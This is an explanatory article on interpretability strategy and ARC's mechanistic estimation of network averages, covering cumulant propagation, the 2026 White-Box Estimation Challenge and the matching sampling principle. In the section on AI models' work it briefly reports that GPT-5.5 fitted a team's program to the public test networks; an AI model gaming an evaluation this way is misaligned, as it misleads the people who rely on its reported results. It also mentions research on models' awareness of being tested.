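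They also doubt that the tools are needed to generate hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because of faulty training data. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Choosing between plausible causes seems harder, and it requires predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

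This disagreement became a public debate in late 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, whether or not its methods gave a deep understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness that it is being tested, in which steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field's original goal is probably dead, because researchers are unlikely to achieve it before companies deploy far more capable systems.

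Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He points to steady progress towards simpler circuits that match the model more rigorously, and argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong. In a comment on the pragmatic proposal, one reader objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have given one.

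The two sides can disagree about the same steering result because a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour is useful for changing it, but can't be used to predict when the behaviour will occur without steering. A developer who wants to know how a model will act in untested situations needs more than control over known cases.

The Alignment Research Center sides with the ambitious camp but argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It studies tiny networks whose tasks language models can easily do, so it regards fully explaining those networks as practically a prerequisite for explaining a language model. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because its main aim is to calculate quantities such as the probability of a rare failure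 from a model's structure, which can work even if no person finds the calculation illuminating.

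## Can a network's average output be calculated from its weights?

A network's average output over random inputs is easier to calculate from its structure than the probability of a rare failure. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed, without choosing any particular input. The mean of the final layer's distribution is the estimate of the average output.

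The network that computes |x₁ − x₂| is small enough to do by hand. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference is then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) replaces the negative half of it with zero. The formula for the mean of a ReLU neuron from the section on surrogates, m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s), gives √2 × 0.399, or about 0.56. By symmetry h₂ has the same mean, so

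mean output = 2/√π ≈ 1.13

This is exact. Sampling would take about 5,700 runs to reach a typical error of one per cent.

The variance needs more care. Each hidden neuron has a variance of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. If the two were independent, the output's variance would be the sum, 1.36. But h₁ and h₂ are never active together, so they have a covariance of −1/π, about −0.32. Including it gives the correct value:

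variance of output = 0.68 + 0.68 + 2 × (−0.32) ≈ 0.73

Calculating even just the mean output of a deeper network requires variances, because the mean of a ReLU neuron depends on s as well as m. An error in one layer's variances therefore leads to an error in the next layer's means.

### The presumption of independence

Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent gave the wrong variance, but independence is a reasonable default assumption when nothing is known about how two quantities are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes estimating the mean of XY as the mean of X times the mean of Y, and revising the estimate if X and Y are found to be related.

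Number theorists already reason this way about primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent events, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30 per cent. Assuming independence would also predict as many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even. Such estimates remain provisional because, without a proof, nobody can rule out another connection that would overturn them.

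Mechanistic estimators also use test results differently from sampling. Suppose a network takes strings of 100 bits, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0. If it outputs 1 on each of 100 test strings, sampling gives an estimate of 1. Under the Alignment Research Center's definition, a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2¹⁰⁰, because the tests show the output for only 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and provide no structural reason to expect the same output on the rest. If the true average is 1, the estimator has to derive that from the weights.

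Christiano and colleagues wanted a single program that would apply the presumption sensibly to any mathematical quantity, given a list of known connections. They set out properties it should have, for example that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and that the estimate of a square should never be negative. They knew of no method with all of these properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An MLP is easier to handle than an arbitrary quantity because it involves only two operations, multiplying by weights and applying an activation function.

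### Means and covariances

The simplest method, mean propagation, carries forward only each neuron's mean. In its crudest form, this amounts to running the network on the average input. The example network's average input is (0, 0), so the estimate is 0 instead of 1.13.

Covariance propagation also carries forward the variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. If x is the list of activations entering a layer and W is the layer's table of weights, then

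mean of Wx = W × (mean of x)

covariance of Wx = W × (covariance of x) × Wᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Both rules are exact for any distribution. In the example, they give the sums entering h₁ and h₂ a variance of 2 each and a covariance of −2.

The activation function is harder, because the mean of ReLU(y) depends on the whole distribution of y. The usual approximation treats the incoming sums of a layer as jointly Gaussian. One justification is the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many weakly related terms tends towards a Gaussian. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) describes the procedure as alternating between two steps. The first works out exactly what a layer does to a Gaussian, and the second replaces the result with the closest Gaussian, the one with the same means and covariances.

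Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron date back at least to 1999, but for a long time methods ignored or approximated the covariances. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series that gives them to any precision. For two ReLU neurons whose incoming sums have mean zero, it begins

covariance of ReLU(y₁) and ReLU(y₂) = s₁s₂ (0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …)

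where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of y₁ and y₂, and ρ is their correlation. For h₁ and h₂, s₁s₂ is 2 and ρ is −1. The first term alone gives −0.50, the first two give −0.34 and the full series gives −0.32.

The coefficients come from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. For a standard Gaussian z,

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

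The polynomials 1, z, z² − 1 and so on are uncorrelated with one another, so stopping the series at a given degree gives the best fit of that degree. The three terms shown add up to the quadratic that approximated a single neuron in the section on surrogates. Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, each degree also contributes a separate term to the covariance series.

Other researchers have worked out the activation step exactly. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives the exact mean and variance for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and Gaussian inputs. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) covers several activation functions and networks in which layers add their input to their output. On random networks with large variances, its method's median error in KL divergence was tens to thousands of times smaller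 than that of common alternatives.

The formulas also work in reverse. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a network's weights and stored activation statistics, and told it that the inputs were Gaussian. The model recovered the means and covariances of the inputs without running the network.

### Beyond the Gaussian approximation

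With Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, the sums entering the hidden neurons are Gaussian, so the Gaussian assumption causes no error. It does cause errors in later layers. The example network's output is never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative about 9 per cent of the time. A neuron in the next layer that computed ReLU(−output) would never activate, so its true mean would be 0, but covariance propagation would give 0.037.

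Cumulants measure such departures from a Gaussian. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of

(X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y)(Z − mean of Z)

Higher-order cumulants measure what remains after subtracting the contributions of the lower orders. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero. To see what the third order adds, let X and Y be independent fair coin tosses worth 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Every pair has a covariance of 0, but the third-order cumulant of all three is 1, because any two of the values determine the third.

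The output of the example network has a third-order cumulant of about 0.62, because its values spread further above the average than below it. Correcting for this reduces the estimate for the extra neuron from 0.037 to 0.006. The correction is a sixth of the incoming sum's third-order cumulant multiplied by a Hermite coefficient of the ReLU. Adding a correction for the fourth-order cumulant alone would raise the estimate back to 0.010, so including another order doesn't always improve the estimate.

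Christiano and colleagues named the general method cumulant propagation. It tracks the cumulants up to some order K and treats the rest as zero, which extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. Multiplying by the weights remains exact. For the third order,

new κ(i, j, k) = sum over all a, b, c of W(i, a) W(j, b) W(k, c) κ(a, b, c)

where κ(a, b, c) is the cumulant of neurons a, b and c in the previous layer. The activation step expresses each new cumulant through the old ones and the Hermite coefficients, in a longer version of the covariance series.

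The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. Tracking only the important ones would save work, but it can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others. If the method assumes the untracked covariance of X and Z is zero, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Estimating the missing covariance as 0.9 × 0.9 fixes this example, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient solution for the higher orders.

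### Neurons that appear twice

Christiano and colleagues found informally that higher orders improved their estimates, but they reported no experiments. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues published an analysis showing that, for wide random networks, the direct version of the method has an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

The trouble comes from cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, and the variance is the simplest example. Two different neurons in a wide random network typically have a correlation ρ of about 1/√n, where n is the width. At a width of 256, ρ is about 1/16 and the second term of the covariance series is about 2 per cent of the first. Dropping that term causes little error, and the error shrinks as the width grows. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1 at any width and the second term is 32 per cent of the first.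 Keeping only the first term would give h₁ a variance of 0.50 instead of 0.68, and every neuron in a wide network would have an error of this kind.

Wu and colleagues avoid the series for such cases by taking a Hermite expansion of the activation function's square as well. This gives the mean of h², from which the variance follows:

variance of h = mean of h² − (mean of h)²

For h₁ this is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Third-order cumulants with a repeated neuron have a similar rule:

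κ(a, a, b) = covariance of a² and b − 2 × (mean of a) × (covariance of a and b)

Wu and colleagues replace every cumulant that has repeated neurons with cumulants of powers of different neurons, which they call power cumulants. They can safely stop the series for power cumulants early.

A second repair, used when K is odd, is to carry forward one extra number that summarises the repeated-neuron cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this number is the average variance of the layer, which is an input to the formula for the mean of a ReLU. When Wu and colleagues removed both repairs, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the team found these details only after they set out to outperform sampling.

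For K = 2, the repaired method uses exact variances but still keeps only the first term for the covariance of two different neurons. At a ReLU layer, it multiplies the covariance of the two incoming sums by both neurons' probabilities of being active. This works if different neurons are nearly uncorrelated, but h₁ and h₂ are not. For the example network, the method would give an output variance of 0.68 + 0.68 − 1.00 = 0.36, half the true value. Kuang and Lin's exact covariances avoid this problem, but the analysis by Wu and colleagues implies that they would make very little difference in wide random networks.

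### The cost of each order

The highest order K determines both the amount of computation and the accuracy. The table gives the leading terms in the number of FLOPs for a ReLU network with L hidden layers of n neurons. One forward pass takes about 2n²L FLOPs.

| K | Highest cumulants tracked | Basic version | Factorised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means | 4n²L | Same |
| 2 | Covariances | 7n³L | Same |
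| 3 | Third order | 2.3n⁴L | 30n³L² |
| 4 | Fourth order | 1.25n⁵L | 24n⁴L² |

Mean propagation takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and covariance propagation at width 256 takes about as much as several hundred. The factorised version stores the largest table of cumulants in a compressed form. It gives the same estimate and removes a factor of the width, n, from the amount of arithmetic, but adds a factor of the depth, L, so it saves work only if the network is wide enough for its depth.

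Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed depth, the factorised version achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in O(n/ε²) steps. Here O means "up to a constant factor", which can depend on the depth. Sampling needs about 1/ε² passes of about n² steps each, or O(n²/ε²) steps, for the same error, so the calculation is faster by a factor of n once the network is wide enough. This result requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². For looser tolerances, the basic version is guaranteed only to match sampling, up to a constant factor.

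The advantage arises because tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the error to about 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, for instance, the factorised version takes about n³ steps and has an error of about 1/n³. Sampling needs n³ passes, or n⁵ steps, to reach the same error, so the advantage is a factor of n². If the tolerance is slightly tighter than 1/n³, the method needs K = 4 and the advantage falls to a factor of n.

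The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other functions with more work. It also establishes little about how depth affects the error. They conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends only on K. If so, at width 256 each extra order would reduce the error about 64-fold in a network with four hidden layers, but only about 21-fold in one with twelve, ignoring the constants. The relative error of sampling does not depend on depth. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its own methods break down as networks get deeper.

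### Particular weights and average weights

Most theory of wide random networks averages over the weights instead of the inputs. For example, it shows that the outputs of very wide networks for a fixed input are nearly Gaussian across random choices of weights. *A concentration result for multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2026) studies the related problem of what one can conclude about a large network's output from its general architecture and partial information about its inputs, without knowing every weight.

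The theory of average networks can't replace the calculation described here. The weights in the last layer of a random network are as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean output is zero when averaged over all networks, but a particular network's mean output usually isn't zero. With one wide hidden layer and the random weights that Wu and colleagues use, an output neuron's mean is typically about 0.8 away from zero. The theory gives this typical size, but the actual size and sign depend on the network's weights. Cumulant propagation uses those weights, so it gives a different estimate for each network.

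Wu and colleagues still rely on random weights. They treat the correlations between different neurons as small because the weights are random, and the error in their theorem is an average over networks with independent Gaussian weights. A few networks could therefore have much larger errors, and the theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

### Tests against sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five networks for each combination of width and depth. They drew the inputs from a standard Gaussian and compared the estimates with the averages from their 17 billion reference runs.

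On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, over a range of seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. It was larger still for rare events. Part of the advantage might have come from comparing against a weak baseline, so Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws. This improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than their own method did.

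The error also fell with width roughly as 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts, even though the proof doesn't cover ReLU networks. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. The method did poorly in narrow networks, where a higher order could make the estimate worse, as the fourth-order correction did for the extra neuron above.

The results are less impressive when measured in time instead of FLOPs. The program still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower on deeper ones. It spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code. It also repeats work. For example, it computes the covariance of neurons 3 and 7 and then computes the same value again for neurons 7 and 3. The published FLOP counts leave out this repetition, so they apply to a more efficient version of the program that nobody has written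 yet. Wu and colleagues expect that better code would close most of the gap. For now, sampling may be the better choice for someone who wants an average quickly, because existing hardware and software run it very efficiently.

The set-up also favours the calculation because a standard Gaussian has a simple exact description, so the method can start without any data. A collection of photographs or conversations has no such description. Sampling still works on these inputs, since it needs only examples, but Wu and colleagues list them as an open problem for the calculation.

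### Training on a calculated average

Training usually estimates a network's average loss from a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Cumulant propagation can supply the average instead, because its estimate changes smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small distillation problem. The teacher was a random network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the student had four layers of 8. The aim was to minimise the average squared difference between the teacher's output A and the student's output B:

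average of (A − B)² = (mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The last term requires the joint distribution of the two outputs. To get it, Wu and colleagues treated the teacher and student as two halves of one network that receive the same input, then used covariance propagation on the combined network. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, on 36 random inputs per step, which took about as many FLOPs. Both students trained for 256 steps.

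Training the student on the calculated average worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that their method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. The second is that the error from a batch of random inputs changes from step to step and partly cancels, while the error in the calculated average is always the same for the same weights, so it can push many successive steps in the same wrong direction.

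## Does the calculation beat sampling on deeper networks?

The advantage that Wu and colleagues measured fell from about a thousandfold with two hidden layers to about a hundredfold with four. To find methods that work better on deeper networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the platform AIcrowd ran the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge from June to October 2026, with $150,000 in prizes. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to estimate the mean activation of every neuron in the last layer over standard Gaussian inputs. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

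The score, which should be as low as possible, combined accuracy with computation:

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

Here C is the computation the program used and B is the budget. Pepper (2026) explains in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* that a program that used a tenth of the budget or less had its error divided by ten, and one that exceeded the budget had its estimates replaced with zeros. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and Phase 2 used networks with 16 layers of 1,024. In both phases the budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes.

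Under this formula, a plain sampler gets the same score whether it uses a tenth of the budget or all of it, because ten times as many runs divide the mean squared error by ten and multiply C/B by ten. In Phase 1 that score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. A calculation that used less than a tenth of the budget therefore needed a mean squared error below 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ to beat plain sampling.

According to one participant, the organisers were due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026, but a search in early December found no official final results for either phase. The scores below come from the public leaderboards and the entrants' own tests. The final ranking depends on a fresh set of networks.

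### Better sampling on 32 layers

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Several entrants described their methods on the contest's forum.

One technique replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones. The contest networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation. This means the average over input lengths can be calculated exactly, and only the directions need sampling. Several teams used a set of directions called a Kerdock design, which has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular lines. Lines from different groups cross at about 86 degrees. Each line gives two opposite directions, making 66,048 directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a version of this design and reached an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷,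 compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the grader's ordinary sampler.

These directions can be improved only slightly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the published methods, reports a proof by the entrant kaileh57 that no fixed set of the same size can do more than 0.023 per cent better. The proof uses a theoretical model of very wide networks and assumes that no direction has a negative weight in the average.

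Entrants also saved computation for neurons whose behaviour was uncertain because they were active on only some inputs. The program can use a short test run to find neurons that never activate and leave them out. A neuron that is always active passes on its incoming sum unchanged, so its mean follows directly from the means in the previous layer. But removing too many rarely active neurons reduces accuracy. In one test, a stricter threshold narrowed the network by another 7 per cent and doubled the error.

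The best documented entries combined sampling with some calculation. Team Puffi ran its networks on the Kerdock directions, calculated the means at layer 9 separately, and used the difference between the calculated means and those from the runs to correct the final estimate. The correction reduced the error by 18 per cent, and the entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

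Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far better than any published technique could explain. The organisers removed both when they recalculated the scores, and one of the entrants later reappeared mid-table with an ordinary entry. Another entrant had found an error in the FLOP counter that roughly doubled the effective budget, and publicly declared the affected entry invalid.

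After the removals, the leading score was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, from an entrant who had not published a method. That entry's mean squared error was about a fifth of what the Kerdock directions achieve. Giving the 129 groups of directions unequal weights may make that improvement possible. In a test by the entrant andrei_bulzan, weights chosen using the true answers reduced the error about fivefold, even on neurons not used to choose the weights. Weights chosen from information available in the contest reduced it by only about 1 per cent.

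The published methods are also a selective sample. According to jamesrahenry, one entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, and almost none of them had a public description.

### Why the calculation lost

Covariance propagation took less than 1 per cent of the Phase 1 budget, but Pepper measured its error at 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, about nine times too high to compete with plain sampling. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reduced the error to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ with corrections tuned for this depth. But it used 17 per cent of the budget, so its score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ was still worse than plain sampling's. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* replaced a calculation with an improved sampler and scored 23 times better.

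Third-order cumulants should have helped, but updating the full table would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget. Pepper therefore tracked only the cumulants κ(a, a, b), in which one neuron appears twice. In the deeper half of the network, these estimates explained 50 per cent of the variance in the true values, compared with 93 per cent for a calculation with the full table. The entry's final error was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

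The full table would not have been accurate enough anyway. Team Puffi also built an estimator that uses no sampling and approximates the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns in each layer. jamesrahenry gives its error as about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which was 77 per cent lower than the error of Wu and colleagues' third-order method and 48 per cent lower than that of their fourth-order method, implying errors of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for those two. Even if the third-order method had taken no computation, its score of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ would have been nearly twice as bad as plain sampling's. The fourth-order method might just have beaten plain sampling, but it would have needed around a hundred times the budget.

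Small errors built up over the 32 layers. The entrant trim_qewas found that 95 per cent of the error at a typical layer came from the layer before. To see how much better the calculation could get, trim_qewas replaced its means and covariances with the true values at every layer, which improved the score to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding each individual neuron's true third- and fourth-order cumulants improved it further, to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹.

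jamesrahenry concludes from these figures that this whole class of methods loses in Phase 1, because even the second score was no better than second place. But the entry above it was one of those the organisers later removed, and 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ is less than half the score of the entry that now leads. The figures don't rule out a winning calculation. They show that it would have to keep track of the cumulants through 32 layers much more accurately than any published method does.

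### Third-order cumulants on 16 layers

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. In September, 504aldo, an entrant in about tenth place, published a complete sampling-free method in *Everything we tried*. The table shows how it developed from covariance propagation.

| Version | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
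|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% (charged as 10%) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third-order cumulants, rearranged | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With approximate fourth-order cumulants | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With older contributions compressed | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 37% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| With faster matrix multiplication | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

504aldo puts plain sampling's score on these networks at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times worse than the score of the calculation's final version. Sampling's error is also roughly 200 times larger when both methods use a quarter of the budget, because a plain sampler's score doesn't depend on how many runs it uses. If the best documented techniques from Phase 1 improved sampling sevenfold here too, the calculation would still be about 30 times better.

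The factorised third-order method of Wu and colleagues would have taken 3.7 times the budget. It stores the cumulants as a sum of contributions, one from each ReLU layer, and passes every contribution through all the later layers. 504aldo noticed that the next layer uses only the cumulants in which a neuron is repeated, κ(i, i, i) and κ(i, i, j), and rearranged the algebra to compute only those. This reduced the work for each contribution from about seven matrix multiplications per layer to four, without changing the result.

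The fourth-order cumulants took too much computation to track, so 504aldo estimated most of what the method needs from them by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer, fitted on eight example networks. Another entrant tested a similar rule and found that it worked almost perfectly in the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities. The final error is better evidence for the shortcut. It was 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ with the shortcut, 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ with the full calculation and 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ with neither.

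504aldo made the next large saving through compression. A contribution becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions as it passes through more layers, so 504aldo stored it in 384 dimensions instead of 1,024 after four layers, and in 224 after seven. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices then saved about as much as compression had.

504aldo also describes a barrier to compressing the contributions further. To pass through the next ReLU layer, the method has to multiply pairs of tables entry by entry. If each table needs r dimensions, the product can need r². When r is 224, that is about 50,000, far more than the 1,024 available. The program therefore has to expand the compressed tables to full size at every layer. Discarding the older contributions would avoid this, but it made the error at least six times larger.

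The barrier may apply only to this way of storing the cumulants. On 10 September the leading entry had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16 per cent of the budget, so it was better on both measures. 504aldo didn't know how that entry worked.

### The work of AI models

AI models did much of the work in both phases. The Alignment Research Center encouraged this, partly to see how much progress the models could make on a problem with a clear score. 504aldo reports choosing the directions and running the experiments, while Claude wrote every line of the estimator. Pepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. After the deadline, Claude found that a trained component at the centre of Pepper's program used 61 per cent of the computation and contributed almost nothing. Deleting it would have improved the score from 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.50 × 10⁻⁶.

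The models also made it harder to judge how independent the entries were. The entrant andrei_bulzan, who wrote an 82-page report without editing a line of code by hand, suggested that many teams may have arrived at similar methods because they used similar models. Another team found that GPT-5.5 had fitted its program to the public test networks. In Phase 2, a participant counted 13 exact copies of 504aldo's published program under other accounts.

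### Depth relative to width

The reversal between the phases fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the calculation's error depends on the ratio of depth to width. The ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. It was also 1/64 in their original experiment on four layers of 256 neurons, where the calculation beat sampling.

If the conjectured limit describes the actual error, then moving from second-order to third-order cumulants should reduce the error about 8-fold in Phase 1 and 64-fold in Phase 2, ignoring constant factors. The entrants' figures are fairly close to this:

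| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth/width | 32/256 = 1/8 | 16/1,024 = 1/64 |
| Error of sampling with the full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error of covariance propagation | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Error with third-order cumulants | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reduction from the third order | about 5-fold | 88-fold |

These figures come from different programs and different sets of networks. Two shapes are also too few to separate the effect of the ratio from the effects of width and depth. A better test would keep the ratio fixed while changing the width.

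jamesrahenry compared a basic calculation with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. The depth at which sampling caught up was 24 layers at width 128, 32 layers at width 256 and between 32 and 48 layers at width 512. If only the ratio mattered, a network four times as wide should have allowed four times the depth, not at most twice.

This result doesn't contradict the conjecture, however, because the sampler also got more runs on wider networks. To match the calculation's FLOPs, it used 2n runs at width n, so its error relative to the variance of a single output was 1/(2n). If the calculation's relative error is a constant c times (L/n)², as the conjecture suggests for covariance propagation, the two are equal when

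L = √(n/2c)

The crossover depth should therefore double when the width quadruples, which roughly matches the measurements.

The crossover also depends on how much computation is available. At the Phase 1 shape, jamesrahenry's calculation was about as accurate as 512 sampled runs. But the contest penalized 6,500 runs no more than 512, so sampling could easily overtake it. Sampling error keeps falling with more runs, while a calculation's error stays the same until someone adds another order or improves an approximation. In Phase 2, a plain sampler would need about 56 times the full budget to match 504aldo's error.

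ARC had hoped that some mechanistic estimator could always beat random sampling, at least slightly. If sampling has a squared error of σ²/N after N runs, its squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … add up to σ²(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite. They found estimators that do so for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of settings satisfy a random logic formula. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which makes the general conjecture very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute ARC's weaker conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always at least match sampling, but ARC considers it slight evidence against that conjecture.

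Hilton and colleagues also point out that evenly spread samples often beat random ones in the same way, although that method isn't mechanistic. The Kerdock directions, for example, are chosen without looking at the network's weights.

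## Can the calculation be extended to trained networks?

The theorem behind cumulant propagation covers networks with random, independent weights. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. Such a proof first shows that a statement holds for the number 1, then that it carries over from each number to the next. Training starts from random weights, so the missing step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes them. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

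### What training changes

In a wide random network, neurons are only weakly related, so the calculation can ignore relationships among larger groups of them. In a trained network those relationships can be strong. In the earlier example, X and Y are fair coin tosses worth 1 or −1, and Z is their product. A trained layer could compute Z as 1 − |X − Y|, using the two-neuron network from the first section. A later neuron that computes ReLU(X + Y + Z − 2) outputs 1 when all three values are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.25. But every pair of the three values is uncorrelated, so covariance propagation treats their sum as a Gaussian with variance 3 and estimates the mean as 0.11.

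Third-order cumulants would reveal this connection, but training can create connections of any order. Suppose a network computes the product of nine fair coin tosses, each scored as +1 or −1. Any nine of the ten values (the tosses and their product) are independent, so no cumulant below the tenth order can detect the connection among all ten. A layer of 256 neurons has about 4 × 10¹⁷ tenth-order cumulants, far too many to track.

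Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training has selected for low loss, and a random part that the existing method can handle. In the example, the structured part would include the fact that Z is the product of X and Y, which makes the correct mean easy to calculate. They leave the details to future work and think that finding the structure will probably require a record of training as well as the final weights.

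### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls a description of a network's structure advice. Its *Competing with sampling* proposes a standard for what an estimator should achieve with good advice, called the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, meaning a network's design without its weights, and let θ be the weights and x the input. The estimator G receives the weights, the advice π and a tolerance ε. In its first version, the principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε

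time taken by G ≤ constant × (time of one forward pass)/ε²

(G(θ, π, ε) − mean of M(θ, x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M(θ, x)

and G is mechanistic. Apart from the constant, the right-hand sides are the time and expected squared error of 1/ε² random runs.

The last condition rules out sampling. As in the earlier example of 100 test strings, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC researcher Mike Winer gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Each whole number up to 2³⁰ has a value of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 515 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have the value 1. Sampling estimates the average as 30/1,000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator that starts by assuming the two values are equally common and different numbers are unrelated gives 30/2³⁰, or about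 0.00000003. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here.

Choosing the numbers at random doesn't break this rule. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so an estimator can't measure the correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs and assume it holds on the rest.

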